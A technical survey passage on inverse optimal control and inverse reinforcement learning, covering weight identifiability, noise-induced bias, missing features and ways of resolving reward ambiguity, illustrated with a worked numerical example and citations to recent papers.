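Borum (2024) extends the approach to continuous time in *Derivation of the recovery matrix for continuous-time inverse optimal control problems*. Chen (2023) extends it to agents whose states or inputs have limits that the observer doesn't know, in *Inverse Optimal Control for Dynamic Systems with Inequality Constraints*. Chen takes the largest and smallest values in the segment as possible limits and estimates their multipliers together with the weights.

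### Several separate segments

An observer may have several short segments of motion, perhaps because something blocked the view or the agent was seen on different occasions. *Inverse Optimal Control from Demonstration Segments* (Jin, 2020) turns each segment into a linear constraint on the weights and adds the constraints one at a time. The paper tests this method in simulation on a two-joint arm and a quadrotor.

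Each segment has its own unknown costate because a different future follows it. Eliminating that costate generally uses n of the segment's equations, so when R₂ has rank n, a segment of l steps gives at most ml − n equations for the weights. In the running example, a hundred separate one-step segments would give no equations for the weights, while one two-step segment determines the ratio.

Segments can still be worth combining if they show different motion. For the object on a line, any three steps of the run from position 16 give 4w₁ − 2w₂ + w₃ = 0, and the first three steps of the run from position 36 give 72w₁ − 6w₂ − 37w₃ = 0. Neither segment determines the weights alone, but the two together do. This takes six observed steps, whereas four consecutive steps from the second run would be enough.

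### An unknown horizon

The observer can find the weights without knowing the horizon, but needs the horizon to predict the agent's behaviour. The costate in the kernel of R contains some information about the horizon. After two steps of the run from 13, the observer knows that the weights are equal and that, if both are 1, λ(3) = 2. The input equation then predicts u(3) = −1, so the next state is 1, and the state equation gives λ(4) = 2 − 2·1 = 0. The observer would expect a zero costate after the last step of a run with a free end and no final cost, and can therefore infer from two steps that the run lasts three.

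This calculation is very sensitive to errors: for this system, a mistake in the costate eventually grows by a factor of about 2.6 with each predicted step. The agent's behaviour also hardly depends on the horizon when it is distant. The ratio of input to state is −0.6176 with four steps left and −0.6180 with five, so an observer would have to measure it to within about 0.05% to distinguish the two cases.

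Qu and colleagues estimate the horizon together with the weights and the target state, for an agent with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. They estimate the weights first, then find the horizon by binary search. Their method requires at least n trajectories whose final observed states are linearly independent. Segments of these trajectories are enough if the cost depends only on effort and the final distance from the target. If the cost also depends on the states along the way, the observer needs whole trajectories. One short window therefore isn't enough for this method, though it may be enough to find the weights alone.

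### Weights that change during the run

An agent may also change its priorities partway through the trajectory. A window that lies entirely within one phase still gives the right weights for that phase, because the costate at the window's end accounts for later costs even if their weights differ, but a window that includes a change can give badly misleading weights.

Suppose the agent in the running example starts at 253 and has four steps. The weight on x² is always 1, while the weight on u² is 1 for the first two steps and 4 for the last two. If the agent knows this in advance, its best inputs are −159, −65, −9 and −4, which give the states 94, 29, 20 and 16. An observer who assumes constant weights and uses two-step windows gets:

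| Steps in window | Estimated weight on u², relative to x² |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.52 |
| 3 and 4 | 4 |

The middle estimate is lower than either of the true values. Nothing in that window shows that the estimate is wrong, because two equations in three unknowns always have a nonzero solution. A longer window would reveal the error. Steps 1 to 3 give the ratios 1 and 0.52, and no constant weights can satisfy both, so the recovery matrix has full rank.

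Jin, Kulić and colleagues, in *Inverse Optimal Control for Multiphase Cost Functions*, move a window of adjustable length along the trajectory to estimate both the weights in each phase and the unknown times at which they switch. Their method relies on the weights staying constant within each phase. If the weights can change at every step, each new step usually adds more unknowns than equations, so the observer needs prior assumptions about how the weights vary.

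## Noise, imperfect behaviour and missing features

Even when an agent's priorities do not change, sensor errors, small mistakes by the agent, or the omission of a feature it cares about can prevent any constant weights from fitting a recording. Each of these usually gives the matrix of optimality equations full rank, so the rank test, taken literally, would reject almost every real recording.

### Rank as a matter of degree

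The observer can ask instead how nearly the equations hold. Suppose the measured matrix is R + E, where R is the matrix that perfect data would give and E is an error that stretches no unit vector beyond length ε. Let w be the true solution, scaled to length 1, and let v be the unit vector with the smallest residual in the measured matrix. Because Rw = 0, the measured residual of w is at most ε, and that of v can't be larger. The length of Rv is therefore at most 2ε. If s is the second-smallest singular value of R, the part of v that points away from w has a length of at most

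2ε / s

The weights are identifiable in the exact sense whenever s is above zero, but if s is smaller than 2ε, the bound does not restrict the direction of v.

The three-step run of the object on a line from position 35 shows how this happens. Its matrix S has rank three, which is enough to determine four weights up to scale, but its nonzero singular values are 124, 28 and 0.73. If a sensor records the last input as 5.1 instead of 5, a 2% error, the solution changes from (1, 0, 1, 1) to (0.98, −0.18, 0.82, 1), and two of the weights move by 18% of the weight on effort.

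A longer record doesn't necessarily help. Take the running example with an endless horizon, where each step gives the equation q·x(k) = r·(u(k+1) − u(k)) and both weights are 1. Let the observer know the states exactly but measure each input with an independent error of standard deviation 0.01. (Someone with exact states could calculate the inputs, but the example is easier to follow with one source of error.) With perfect data, the two columns of the matrix are equal and opposite, so one singular value is zero. With noise, typical values are:

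| Equations used | Larger singular value | Smaller singular value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 28 |
| 100 | 0.59 | 0.10 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 2.5 |

The gap that should reveal the weights narrows as the trajectory gets longer, because the state is almost zero after a few steps and every later row is mostly noise.

### How noise biases the fit

Each equation gives its own estimate of r/q, namely x(k) divided by the difference between two inputs. The error in that difference has a standard deviation of 0.014 at every step, while the difference itself shrinks by a factor of 2.6 per step:

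| Step k | True difference | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.382 | 4% |
| 2 | 0.146 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.056 | 25% |
| 4 | 0.021 | 66% |
| 5 | 0.008 | 174% |

It seems natural to combine the equations by least squares. Suppose the observer fixes q at 1 and chooses r to minimise the sum of squared residuals. Let S₂ be the sum of x(k)² over the run, which is about 0.171, N the number of equations and σ the standard deviation of the noise. The estimate is then close to

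S₂ / (S₂ + 2Nσ²)

The estimate of r is 0.90 with 100 equations and 0.46 with 1,000, although the true value is 1. The noise multiplies r in the residual, so a smaller r reduces the effect of the noise, and this pulls the estimate down. Late data add noise without signal, and with enough of them the estimate goes to zero.

If the observer fixes r at 1 and estimates q instead, the noise no longer multiplies the unknown. The estimate of q is correct on average, with a standard error of 2.7%, whether the record has 100 equations or 1,000. Other ways of fixing the scale give answers in between:

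| What the observer fixes | r/q from 100 equations | r/q from 1,000 equations |
|---|---|---|
| q = 1 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Length of (q, r) = 1 | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| q + r = 1 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| r = 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Fixing r works here only because the states are exact. If the measured states had independent errors of the same size, fixing r would give q as 0.63 with 1,000 equations, so r/q would be about 1.6. Fixing q would still give an r/q of 0.46.

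Statisticians call this an errors-in-variables problem, because the noise is in the coefficients of the equations as well as in their residuals. In *Inverse Optimal Control as an Errors-in-Variables Problem*, Rickenbach, Scampicchio and Zeilinger (2024) use total least squares, which allows for errors in every column. They work with several imperfect demonstrations and prove consistency for linear systems with quadratic features and zero-mean additive noise.

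The running example allows two simpler remedies. An observer who stops after five equations gets an average estimate of 0.99 with a standard error of about 3%. An observer who knows σ can subtract 2Nσ² from the denominator, which removes most of the bias. Even with this correction, later data make the estimate less precise, as the standard error rises from about 3% with 100 equations to 7% with 1,000.

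Path matching also avoids the problem. For each r, the observer computes the optimal path from the known start and compares the inputs along it with the measured ones. The standard error of the estimated r is about 5% and hardly changes after the first ten steps. The computed inputs are near zero late in the run for every positive r, so the late noise doesn't favour one value over another.

### Three faults with similar residuals

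Measurement error leaves the agent's behaviour intact and corrupts only the record. If the agent itself makes small mistakes, the record may be perfect and the equations still fail. In the running example, suppose the agent adds a random slip ε(k), again with a standard deviation of 0.01, to each input, and then responds to the state it actually reaches. With both weights at 1, the residual of the equation at step k is

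2.618·ε(k) − ε(k+1)

The slip at step k also changes x(k), so the residual is correlated with the data, and neither way of fixing the scale removes the resulting bias. With q fixed, the estimate of r is about 0.75 from 100 equations and 0.05 from 1,000. On a very long record it approaches −0.38, a negative weight that makes the agent appear to prefer effort.

The record still contains information about the weights. If the observer fits the rule "input = −g × state" to it, the slips average out and g is close to 0.618. The infinite-horizon formula then gives r/q to within about 5%. This works because the rule describes how the agent reacts after a slip, whereas the optimality equations assume that every slip was planned. Maximum-entropy methods also allow for slips, but they require an assumption about how the slips are distributed.

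The third fault is a missing feature. Suppose the agent aims for 0.1 instead of zero, so that its true cost is (x − 0.1)² + u², but the observer lists only x² and u² as features, omitting the term linear in x. The agent settles at 0.1 and stays there without effort, which no positive weight on x² can explain. The table compares the three faults, and the correct answer in every cell is 1.

| Fault | r with q fixed: 100 / 1,000 equations | q with r fixed: 100 / 1,000 equations |
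|---|---|---|
| Errors in measured inputs | 0.90 / 0.46 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Slips by the agent | 0.75 / 0.05 | 0.86 / 0.09 |
| Missing target of 0.1 | 1.40 / 1.40 | 0.16 / 0.02 |

The convention that was best for measurement error is the worst when a target is missing, so an observer can't know which remedy to apply from a large residual alone.

The dynamics provide one way to distinguish slips in behaviour from measurement errors. A slip changes the input and the next state together, so the record still satisfies x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k+1). Measurement errors usually break this relation, whatever the weights are. The test requires accurate dynamics and separate measurements of states and inputs. It cannot detect measurement errors if the observer calculated the inputs from the states, and a gust of wind or an error in the model would look like a faulty sensor.

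A missing feature may leave a pattern in the residual. With the missing target, the residual settles at 0.1 instead of scattering around zero. Sometimes different parts of the run give conflicting weights. For the object that starts at position 36, the true weights on x1², x2² and u² are (4, 11, 6), so the true ratio of the last weight to the first is 1.5. An observer who omits x2² gets a ratio of 1.9 from one equation and 5.4 from the next. On the single-mode run from position 16, all the equations agree exactly on a ratio of −4, and the observer can detect the error only because the ratio cannot be negative.

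Some omissions leave no trace at all. Let the agent in the running example also care about (x + u)², the squared position it would reach by repeating its last input, with a weight of 1. The identity

(x + u)² = x² + 2u² + (2xu − u²)

has a shaping term in the last bracket, equal to the change in x² over the step. Over an endless run, the agent therefore behaves exactly as if its cost were 2x² + 3u². An observer with only x² and u² on the list finds r/q = 1.5, with no residual, and predicts the agent perfectly from every start. The mistake would matter in a different system. If each unit of input moved the state half as far, the agent would behave as if the ratio were 1.25.

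Bečanović, Miller and colleagues (2022) point out in *Assessing the Quality of a Set of Basis Functions* that earlier work assumed the true cost was a combination of the listed features and the list was consistent with the data. They propose projecting the data onto the set of trajectories that are globally optimal for some weighting of the listed features. If the distance between the data and this set were well above the known sensor error, it would mean that the list is incomplete or the agent isn't optimal, though it wouldn't show which. A small distance is weaker evidence that the list is complete, since the fit can be perfect even when a feature is missing, as it was with (x + u)².

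Slips and missing features are also hard to separate in principle. Bobu and colleagues treat a low fitted scale for the weights as a sign that the person cares about something outside the robot's list of features, but a careless person would also produce a low scale. If the carelessness is systematic, such as always braking late, one could equally well call it a preference. One run from one start gives little help, because the observer can't check whether the same deviation happens again.

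### Inconsistency of residual fitting

More data normally removes the error caused by noise, but this requires a consistent estimator, one that converges to the right answer as the number of independent observations grows. Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2015), in *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data*, proved that neither the residual method of Keshavarz and colleagues nor a related method based on variational inequalities is consistent in general, even when the model is correct and the parameters are identifiable.

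Their explanation is that these methods measure the wrong error. Noise moves the recorded decisions, but the methods minimise how far those decisions are from satisfying the optimality conditions. In the running example, suppose an observer records the first five equations in many runs from the same start, with an input noise of 0.1. With q fixed, the estimate of r converges to 0.63, and more runs would not correct it. With r fixed and exact states, residual fitting gives the right answer from the same data. The observer therefore has to know where the noise is to choose the right version.

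Aswani and colleagues instead estimate the parameters together with cleaned versions of the decisions. As in path matching, the cleaned decisions must be exactly optimal, and the fit minimises their average squared distance from the measured ones. Aswani and colleagues prove two kinds of consistency, under different conditions. Risk consistency means that the predictions become as good as the model allows, even if the model is wrong. Estimation consistency means that the parameters converge to the true ones. It requires that different parameters give different decisions in circumstances that actually occur, so the method can't recover weights that the data don't identify.

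The improvement makes the problem harder to solve. With noise, it is NP-hard even when the forward problem is convex, whereas residual fitting is convex. One of the two proposed algorithms searches a grid of parameter values, which is practical for at most four or five parameters.

Two recent papers use convex optimisation to obtain consistent estimates. *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems* (the 2025 paper containing the objection to first-order conditions) considers an agent that minimises a discounted cost over an infinite horizon with random dynamics. The method looks for weights together with a function V, the cost still to come. For every state and action, the immediate cost plus the discounted expected V at the next state must be at least V at the present state. For the actions the agent took, the two sides should be equal. These conditions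 guarantee that the agent's actions are globally optimal for those weights. The researchers approximate V by polynomials and can then solve the problem without getting stuck in local minima.

This estimator also minimises a violation of optimality conditions, but it does not conflict with the inconsistency result, because the noise affects only the motion and the states and actions are observed exactly.

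The estimator is consistent in the sense that the agent's policy becomes optimal for the estimated cost as the number of trajectories grows and the polynomial approximation improves. The estimated weights approach the true ones only if the solution is unique. The researchers say that the weights are not identifiable in general, and they leave identifiability to later work. They give the example of an agent that always does nothing, which is optimal for both a cost of a² and a cost of a⁴, where a is the action.

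Wang, Ringh and Zhang (2026), in *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems*, assume that the measurements contain noise with a known distribution. They first estimate the moments of the true states and actions, such as averages of squares and products, and then fit the cost to those moments. This is similar to subtracting 2Nσ² in the running example, where knowing the variance of the noise makes it possible to calculate the average of the true square from the average of the squared measurement. They also use the dynamics to improve the estimates.

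The data again consist of many independent trajectories. An excitation condition requires the observed steps to cover every state that has a non-negligible probability of occurring later. Wang and colleagues also assume that some action in some state is not optimal, which excludes the all-zero cost. That assumption doesn't make the weights unique, since a² and a⁴ both satisfy it. These results also don't establish what happens with one noisy run. Continuing a run after the agent has reached zero can't replace repeating the run.

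### Tests of reliability on simulated movement

*On the Reliability of Inverse Optimal Control* (Colombel, Daney and Charpillet, 2022) uses simulations with known weights to study how much noise makes the recovered weights unreliable in human motion analysis. It judges the reliability of each result from the singular values of the matrix of optimality conditions, computed under different noise levels, models and experimental conditions. With trajectories of a two-joint arm, even a very small amount of noise could lead to completely different weights. At 0.1 degrees of noise, the errors in both the weights and the predicted trajectories were large.

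Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2024), in *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control*, report those findings and conclude that researchers should not use residual fitting in its current form on human movement. They also complain that researchers who use the method rarely solve the forward problem with the recovered weights to check whether the solution reproduces the movement.

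Their alternative searches for the weights, the trajectory and the multipliers at the same time. Like path matching, it minimises the distance to the measured joint angles, but it requires the fitted trajectory to satisfy the optimality conditions exactly instead of solving a complete forward problem for each guess of the weights. Since the conditions are only first-order, the fitted trajectory could in principle be a saddle point, though this did not happen in their tests.

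The test used a simulated arm with two one-metre segments that reached for a fixed point in 1.2 seconds. The cost combined five features: joint velocity, joint torque, hand velocity, joint jerk and the rate of change of torque. One optimal trajectory of 120 samples was generated, and noise was added to each joint at 11 levels from 0.1 to 10 degrees, which gives 121 combinations of noise levels. Each fit used a single noisy trajectory and started from random weights.

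The error in the recovered trajectory grew in proportion to the noise, and only a few combinations produced a large error in the weights. The average fit took 0.55 seconds, compared with 8.24 seconds for a standard path-matching method. These results are much better than the earlier ones for residual fitting at 0.1 degrees.

In some cases the trajectory matched well but the weights did not. Bečanović and colleagues attribute this to correlated features, such as joint velocity and joint jerk. Raising one weight while lowering the other barely changes the optimal movement, and the new movement may fit the noise slightly better. They describe this as overfitting and recommend fitting more than one trajectory. Their method avoids much of the error caused by residual fitting, but some changes in the weights will barely affect the optimal movement whichever method the observer uses.

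These tests also favour the method, because the simulated agent was exactly optimal, the list of features was complete and the noise was independent at each sample. The same is broadly true of *A Robustness Analysis of Inverse Optimal Control of Bipedal Walking* (Rebula, Schaal and colleagues, 2021), which recovered known weights from one optimal trial of a simulated five-link walker and examined the effect of sensor noise. A person whose behaviour is only roughly optimal and whose true cost is unknown is a harder case.

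### Three measures of conditioning

An observer would like a warning before trusting an estimate. Yu and colleagues, who supplied the index of how nearly a wrong cost fits, compute two more indices for linear systems in continuous time. Their problem is harder than the one so far, since the dynamics matrices A and B are unknown as well as the costs. They recover the agent's gains first, then the dynamics, then the cost, and each index concerns one stage:

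| Stage | What the index measures | When it is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Gains K(t) | How well the states of the different runs span all directions | Some direction is missing at some time |
| Dynamics A and B | How much the gains vary over the horizon | Some combination of inputs has a constant gain |
| Costs | How strongly the smallest change of cost violates optimality | Some change of cost violates nothing |

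The first index is the smallest eigenvalue of X(t)X(t)ᵀ over the horizon, where the columns of X(t) are the states of the recorded runs at time t. The second index is needed because the observer sees only the controlled motion, which follows the matrix A − BK(t). A change in B can cancel a change in A if K is constant, but the two have different effects when K varies.

The error bounds show how each stage amplifies the noise. In the first, errors in the inputs are multiplied by at most a constant divided by the index, and errors in the states by up to a constant divided by its square. The bound holds only if the noise is small compared with the index. For the cost, the bound has nearly the same form as the one for singular values:

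error in the cost ≤ 2 × residual of the true cost / (index − error in the matrix)

The matrix here maps a candidate cost to its violations of optimality, and errors from the first two stages enter through it. As the error in the matrix approaches the index, the bound goes to infinity. An estimate may still be good in that case, but it is not guaranteed to be.

The method first averages neighbouring samples to reduce noise. A longer averaging window removes more noise but also blurs the motion. The estimate becomes consistent if sampling gets dense enough for each average to cover many samples in a short time. The number of runs can stay fixed, as long as their starting states are independent.

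In the first experiment, two actuators drove two masses joined by springs for two seconds. The noise was about 3% of the typical signal. The median error in the cost matrices was about 10% of their size with 30 runs and about 5% with 1,000 runs. If independent noise had been the only source of error, using 33 times as many runs would have reduced the error by a factor of nearly six. Blurring and the finite sampling rate probably caused much of the remaining error.

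They also compared the method with an otherwise identical version that estimated A and B by ordinary least squares. On a chain of six masses, with 1,200 runs and 10% noise, using the variation in the gains reduced the squared error in the cost from 0.155 to 0.055. It also reduced the error at every other noise level they tried.

The most useful experiment for an observer used deliberately poor data from a different system with four states and two inputs. The reference case had 16 complete two-second runs, and all three indices were clearly positive. In a second case, the observer saw only the first 0.2 seconds of eight four-second runs with small starting displacements. The state index fell to 0.028, the gain index to 0.005 and the cost index to zero at the precision shown. The squared error in the dynamics rose to 2.00, and the recovered model reproduced the motion very badly.

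In a third case, the runs were complete but the last stage used only the first 3% of each. The state and gain indices remained acceptable, at 0.39 and 1.87, and the squared error in the dynamics was only 0.066. The cost index fell to 0.056, and the cost estimate became much worse. The indices therefore showed which stage had failed. An observer can compute them without knowing the true cost. However, they come from the same noisy data as the estimate, assume that the agent is optimal and the form of the cost is right, and cannot reveal a missing feature.

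With a single run and more than one state variable, the first index is always zero, because recovering the complete gains requires at least as many independent starting states as state variables. An observer who knows the dynamics can compute the weights directly from the optimality equations, as with the object that started at position 35, but then has to rely on the singular values of that one run.

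## What further evidence removes the ambiguity

Weights that fit a record equally well also predict the same behaviour as long as the conditions stay the same, which is enough for some researchers. *Inverse Optimal Control for Linear Quadratic Problem with Poisson Jumps* (2026), for example, looks for any cost whose best feedback gain matches the agent's, even if its weights differ from the true ones.

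The difference matters when conditions change. Cao and colleagues cite the economist Robert Lucas's argument that people change their decision rules when government policy changes. A rule fitted to past behaviour may then fail, and predicting the new behaviour requires knowing the rewards people actually face.

### How a well-fitting cost can go wrong

For the object on a line, the weights (1, 2c, c, 1) on x1², x1·x2, x2² and u² give the same behaviour over an endless run for every c ≥ 0, because 2·x1·x2 + x2² adds up to a boundary term. Suppose each step now moves the position by twice the velocity:

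x1(k+1) = x1(k) + 2·x2(k)

The squared position then changes by 4·x1·x2 + 4·x2² per step. The old combination is not a multiple of this, so it no longer adds up to a boundary term, and costs that were equivalent now recommend different inputs:

| c | Best input, original system | Best input, new system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.481·x1 − 1.250·x2 | −0.346·x1 − 1.572·x2 |
| 1 | −0.481·x1 − 1.250·x2 | −0.382·x1 − 1.618·x2 |
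| 5 | −0.481·x1 − 1.250·x2 | None |

If the true c is 0, acting on c = 1 does little harm. Starting from rest at position 1, it raises the true cost by about 1%. Acting on c = 5 is far worse. In the new system, the object can move through positions 2, 0, −2 and 0 with velocities −1, −1, 1 and 1, and under the c = 5 weights each cycle has a total cost of −4. An agent with these weights could therefore lower its cost without limit by repeating the cycle and never coming to rest. The observer could not have learned of this danger from any record of the original system, however long.

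### A second environment or discount factor

The same calculation suggests observing the agent in both the original system and the new one. In the original system, the observer cannot detect a change of weights in the direction (0, 2, 1, 0), and in the new system the undetectable direction is (0, 1, 1, 0). If the true c is 0, only multiples of the true weights fit both records. Four steps of an endless run from each system are enough, but no amount of data from only one system would be.

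A second system helps only if its undetectable direction differs from that of the first. Doubling the strength of the motor, so that each unit of input changes the velocity by 2, would not help, because the position would still change by the velocity and the undetectable direction would stay the same. For the same reason, every c that fits the original record also correctly predicts the agent's behaviour with the stronger motor.

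Cao and colleagues prove when two policies are enough to identify the reward shared by two maximum-entropy agents with finitely many states and inputs. One policy leaves the agent's value function undetermined, so there is one unknown number per state. If the two agents act in different environments, the observer can write the reward in terms of each agent's value function and set the two expressions equal. This gives one equation for each pair of state and input. With 10 states and 5 inputs, there are 50 equations for 20 unknowns, 10 for each agent. The two policies determine the reward up to a constant if the equations determine both value functions up to constants.

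The agents can even share one environment if they discount the future differently. Suppose the running example's observer adds x·u to the features x² and u². Without discounting, the undetectable direction for the weights on x², x·u and u² is (0, 2, −1). If the agent counts each step half as much as the one before, the direction is (−0.5, 2, −1). One endless run from each agent therefore determines all three weights up to scale. Cao and colleagues prove that a second discount factor is always enough for maximum-entropy agents in one-dimensional linear-quadratic problems.

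In their 10-state example, adding a policy with a discount factor of 0.25 to the one with 0.95 cut the errors in the reward about tenfold. They attributed the remaining errors to the optimisation routine.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the theorem into a rank test. For N states and two environments, they build a matrix with 2N columns from the dynamics and discount factors. The policies determine the reward up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2N − 1. In 100 random examples with 18 states, the matrix always had the required rank of 35.

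When the reward is a weighted sum of d linearly independent features, the matrix gains d columns. If its rank equals the number of columns, 2N + d, the policies determine the weights exactly. If some combination of the features is constant, the rank is at most 2N + d − 1, and the observer can find the reward only up to a constant.

Rolland and colleagues prove that if part of the state changes independently of everything the agent does, the reward always remains ambiguous, no matter how many environments we observe the agent in. For example, if the agent cannot affect the weather, we cannot infer from its behaviour how much it likes sunshine for its own sake.

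This ambiguity may be harmless, and a second rank test checks whether it is. Every reward that fits the observed agents also produces the best behaviour in a new environment if and only if observing an agent there would not rule out any more rewards. In a grid world with wind, observing four agents, each under a different wind pattern, was enough to pass this test. The recovered reward was wrong, but it still produced the best behaviour under a wind pattern that none of the four had faced.

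Their other example was a standard economic model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies randomly. With 400 states and two environments, full identification requires a rank of 799, but the rank was 552. The recovered reward still transferred to a third environment with much larger productivity shocks. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment raised the rank to 803 (2·400 + 3), and they recovered the weights exactly.

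These theorems also assume that the complete policies are known, so someone with only one short run from each environment still has to check that the runs contain enough excitation.

### When the discount factor is unknown

An observer who doesn't know how strongly the agent discounts the future has an additional unknown, and it can be impossible to separate from the weights. In the running example, the state shrinks by a factor of 0.382 at each step. If the agent counts each step γ times as much as the one before, the weight on u² relative to x² is

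0.382 / (0.618·(1 − 0.382γ))

This ratio is 1 without discounting, 0.76 if γ is 0.5, and 0.62 if the agent looks only one step ahead. All three explanations fit the same infinite trajectory exactly.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) study agents that share a reward but have different, unknown discount factors. They show that if the observer assumes the wrong discount factors, there may be no reward that fits, or a wrong reward may fit perfectly and be unique up to a constant.

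They tested three small tasks with three agents each, trying every combination of discount factors in steps of 0.01. Only the true combination allowed any reward to fit. With two agents in the simplest task, every pair of discount factors fitted some reward, and about 40% of those rewards transferred badly to new tasks. Three tasks are too few to show that three agents are generally enough.

### Choosing what to watch

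An observer who can set the agent's task may not need new dynamics. For the object on a line with a two-step horizon, a run from rest at position 1 has the same best path for every c ≥ 0, while a run from position 0 with velocity 1 does not. For a maximum-entropy agent, it is possible to say how much better one start is than another. If the true c is 0 and c is the only unknown, a run that starts with velocity v provides Fisher information about c of

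4.5 + 6v²/β

At a temperature of 1, one run that starts with velocity 10 provides as much information as 134 runs that start at rest, and it determines c to within about 0.04. The starting position does not affect how much information a run provides.

With several unknown weights, the best task depends on what the observer has already seen. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) choose among a fixed set of environments, which may differ in their dynamics or starting states. For each environment, they use the weight Hessian to compare the curvature that a new demonstration would add in each direction with the curvature from earlier demonstrations. The environment's information gain is the largest ratio of added to existing curvature in any direction, and the observer next watches the agent in the environment with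 the highest gain. In the example with one unknown, after ten runs from rest, another run from rest has a gain of 0.1, while a run with velocity 10 has a gain of about 13.

The curvature depends on the true weights, which the observer doesn't know, so Villin and colleagues first cycle through all the environments until their estimate of the weights is good enough to guide the choice of environment. After that, the loss from acting on the estimated reward in the worst available environment falls roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of rounds. This rate doesn't depend on the number of environments. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods to learn an equally transferable reward. The proof requires an amount of initial data that grows with the fourth power of the horizon, but a much shorter initial phase worked well in practice.

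In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the learner select several environments before inferring the reward. If the agent is exactly optimal and the reward depends only on the state, suitably chosen environments determine the reward up to scale and an additive constant. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Villin and colleagues design environments for the same purpose. They report that these environments gave more transferable rewards than random ones did, but they provide no theoretical guarantee.

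If a feature appears in none of the available tasks, choosing well among them cannot reveal its weight. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), which infers a designer's goals by asking the designer to compare candidate rewards, has the same limitation. Its method cannot learn how bad lava is if the training environment contains no lava.

### Prior assumptions

When new observations are impossible, the observer can add an assumption about the weights, commonly that most of them are zero. For the endless run of the object on a line, the weights of the form (1, 2c, c, 1) with the most zeros are (1, 0, 0, 1), so the observer would conclude that c = 0.

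This conclusion depends on how the observer wrote the list of features. Suppose the list contains (x1 + x2)² instead of x1². The new list can express the same costs, but the sparsest cost that fits the record is now (x1 + x2)² + u², which corresponds to c = 1. The record and the assumption of sparsity have not changed, yet the two inferred costs lead to different predictions in the system where the position moves twice as fast.

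Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, use priors for a harder problem, in which the reward may change at every time step. Any policy is then compatible with infinitely many rewards. Their first prior is that the reward changes as rarely as possible. The algorithm works backwards from the end of the run. It extends an interval for as long as one constant reward can explain the policy, then starts a new one. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of changes.

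The test used a five-by-five grid with 50 time steps and a reward that changed five times. The table gives averages over ten random rewards. The last column measures how well the estimated intervals match the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the match expected by chance.

| Trajectories | Changes found | Match with true intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.73 |
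| 4,000,000 | 4.8 | 0.97 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.00 |

With less data, the method finds fewer reward changes than actually occurred, because the uncertainty in the estimated policy allows explanations with fewer changes. Even the perfect result in the last row depends on the prior. The same policy is compatible with rewards that change at all 50 steps, and if the true reward had changed that way, the algorithm would still have returned the explanation with the fewest changes. It also places the changes as early as possible, so other solutions may have equally few changes at later times.

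Their second prior is that the rewards at all time steps are combinations of a few features, which the observer doesn't know in advance. The observer uses a convex approximation to look for a sequence of rewards that spans as few dimensions as possible. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay learned such a reward on an open grid and used it to predict behaviour on a grid with added walls. The true behaviour had a log-likelihood of −1.252 under the learned reward, −1.250 under the true reward, and −1.324 and −1.355 under two earlier methods. The true reward in this test combined just two features, so the result shows how well the method works when its assumption holds.

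### Reporting every cost that fits

An observer who has no good reason to choose a particular prior can report all the compatible weights. If the cost on the state is never negative, the two-step run from rest at position 1 is compatible with every c from 0 to 1. Reporting only the midpoint, 0.5, would hide the other compatible values.

The whole range can still give useful predictions, even though the weights are quite uncertain. In the system where the position moves by twice the velocity, an agent at rest at position 1 with an infinite horizon would choose an input between −0.346 and −0.382 for any c in the range, which is a fairly precise prediction. Without the assumption about the state cost, the compatible values would include c = 5, for which no best input exists.

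In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) compute the set of rewards compatible with several imperfect demonstrators. For each demonstrator, the observer states a limit on how far its total reward falls below the best possible. Each limit is a linear constraint on the reward, and the set contains the rewards that satisfy every constraint. Adding a demonstrator can therefore shrink the set but never enlarge it. If the stated limits are correct, the true reward stays in the set, and the set can become accurate if the demonstrators are varied enough, even when none is close to optimal.

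One experiment used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. Under the reward recovered from one demonstrator, the truly optimal behaviour scored 0.389 below the best possible score. With 20 demonstrators, the shortfall was 0.043. The shortfall for a maximum-entropy method barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it fitted a single reward to the combined behaviour of demonstrators who all made many mistakes.

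The set always contains the constant reward, so the researchers still needed a rule for choosing one member. They took the reward that most favours the demonstrators over a deliberately poor baseline. Lazzati and Metelli instead use a central point of the set in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025). In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), they choose a reward to suit its intended use, even if it lies outside the set. Both are sensible ways to choose, but neither adds information about which reward is true.

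A posterior distribution gives each candidate a probability, which a set does not, but it requires a prior and a model of the agent's mistakes. Suppose the observer starts with all values of c between 0 and 1 equally likely and then sees the two-step run from rest. If the agent is exactly optimal, the posterior equals the prior, because every c leads to that run. If the agent follows the maximum-entropy model at a known temperature, with the weights on x1² and u² known to be 1, and happens to take the best path, the mean of c rises only from 0.50 to 0.55. Comparing the posterior with the prior shows how little the run revealed about c, which a single best estimate would not.

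### Language models and people

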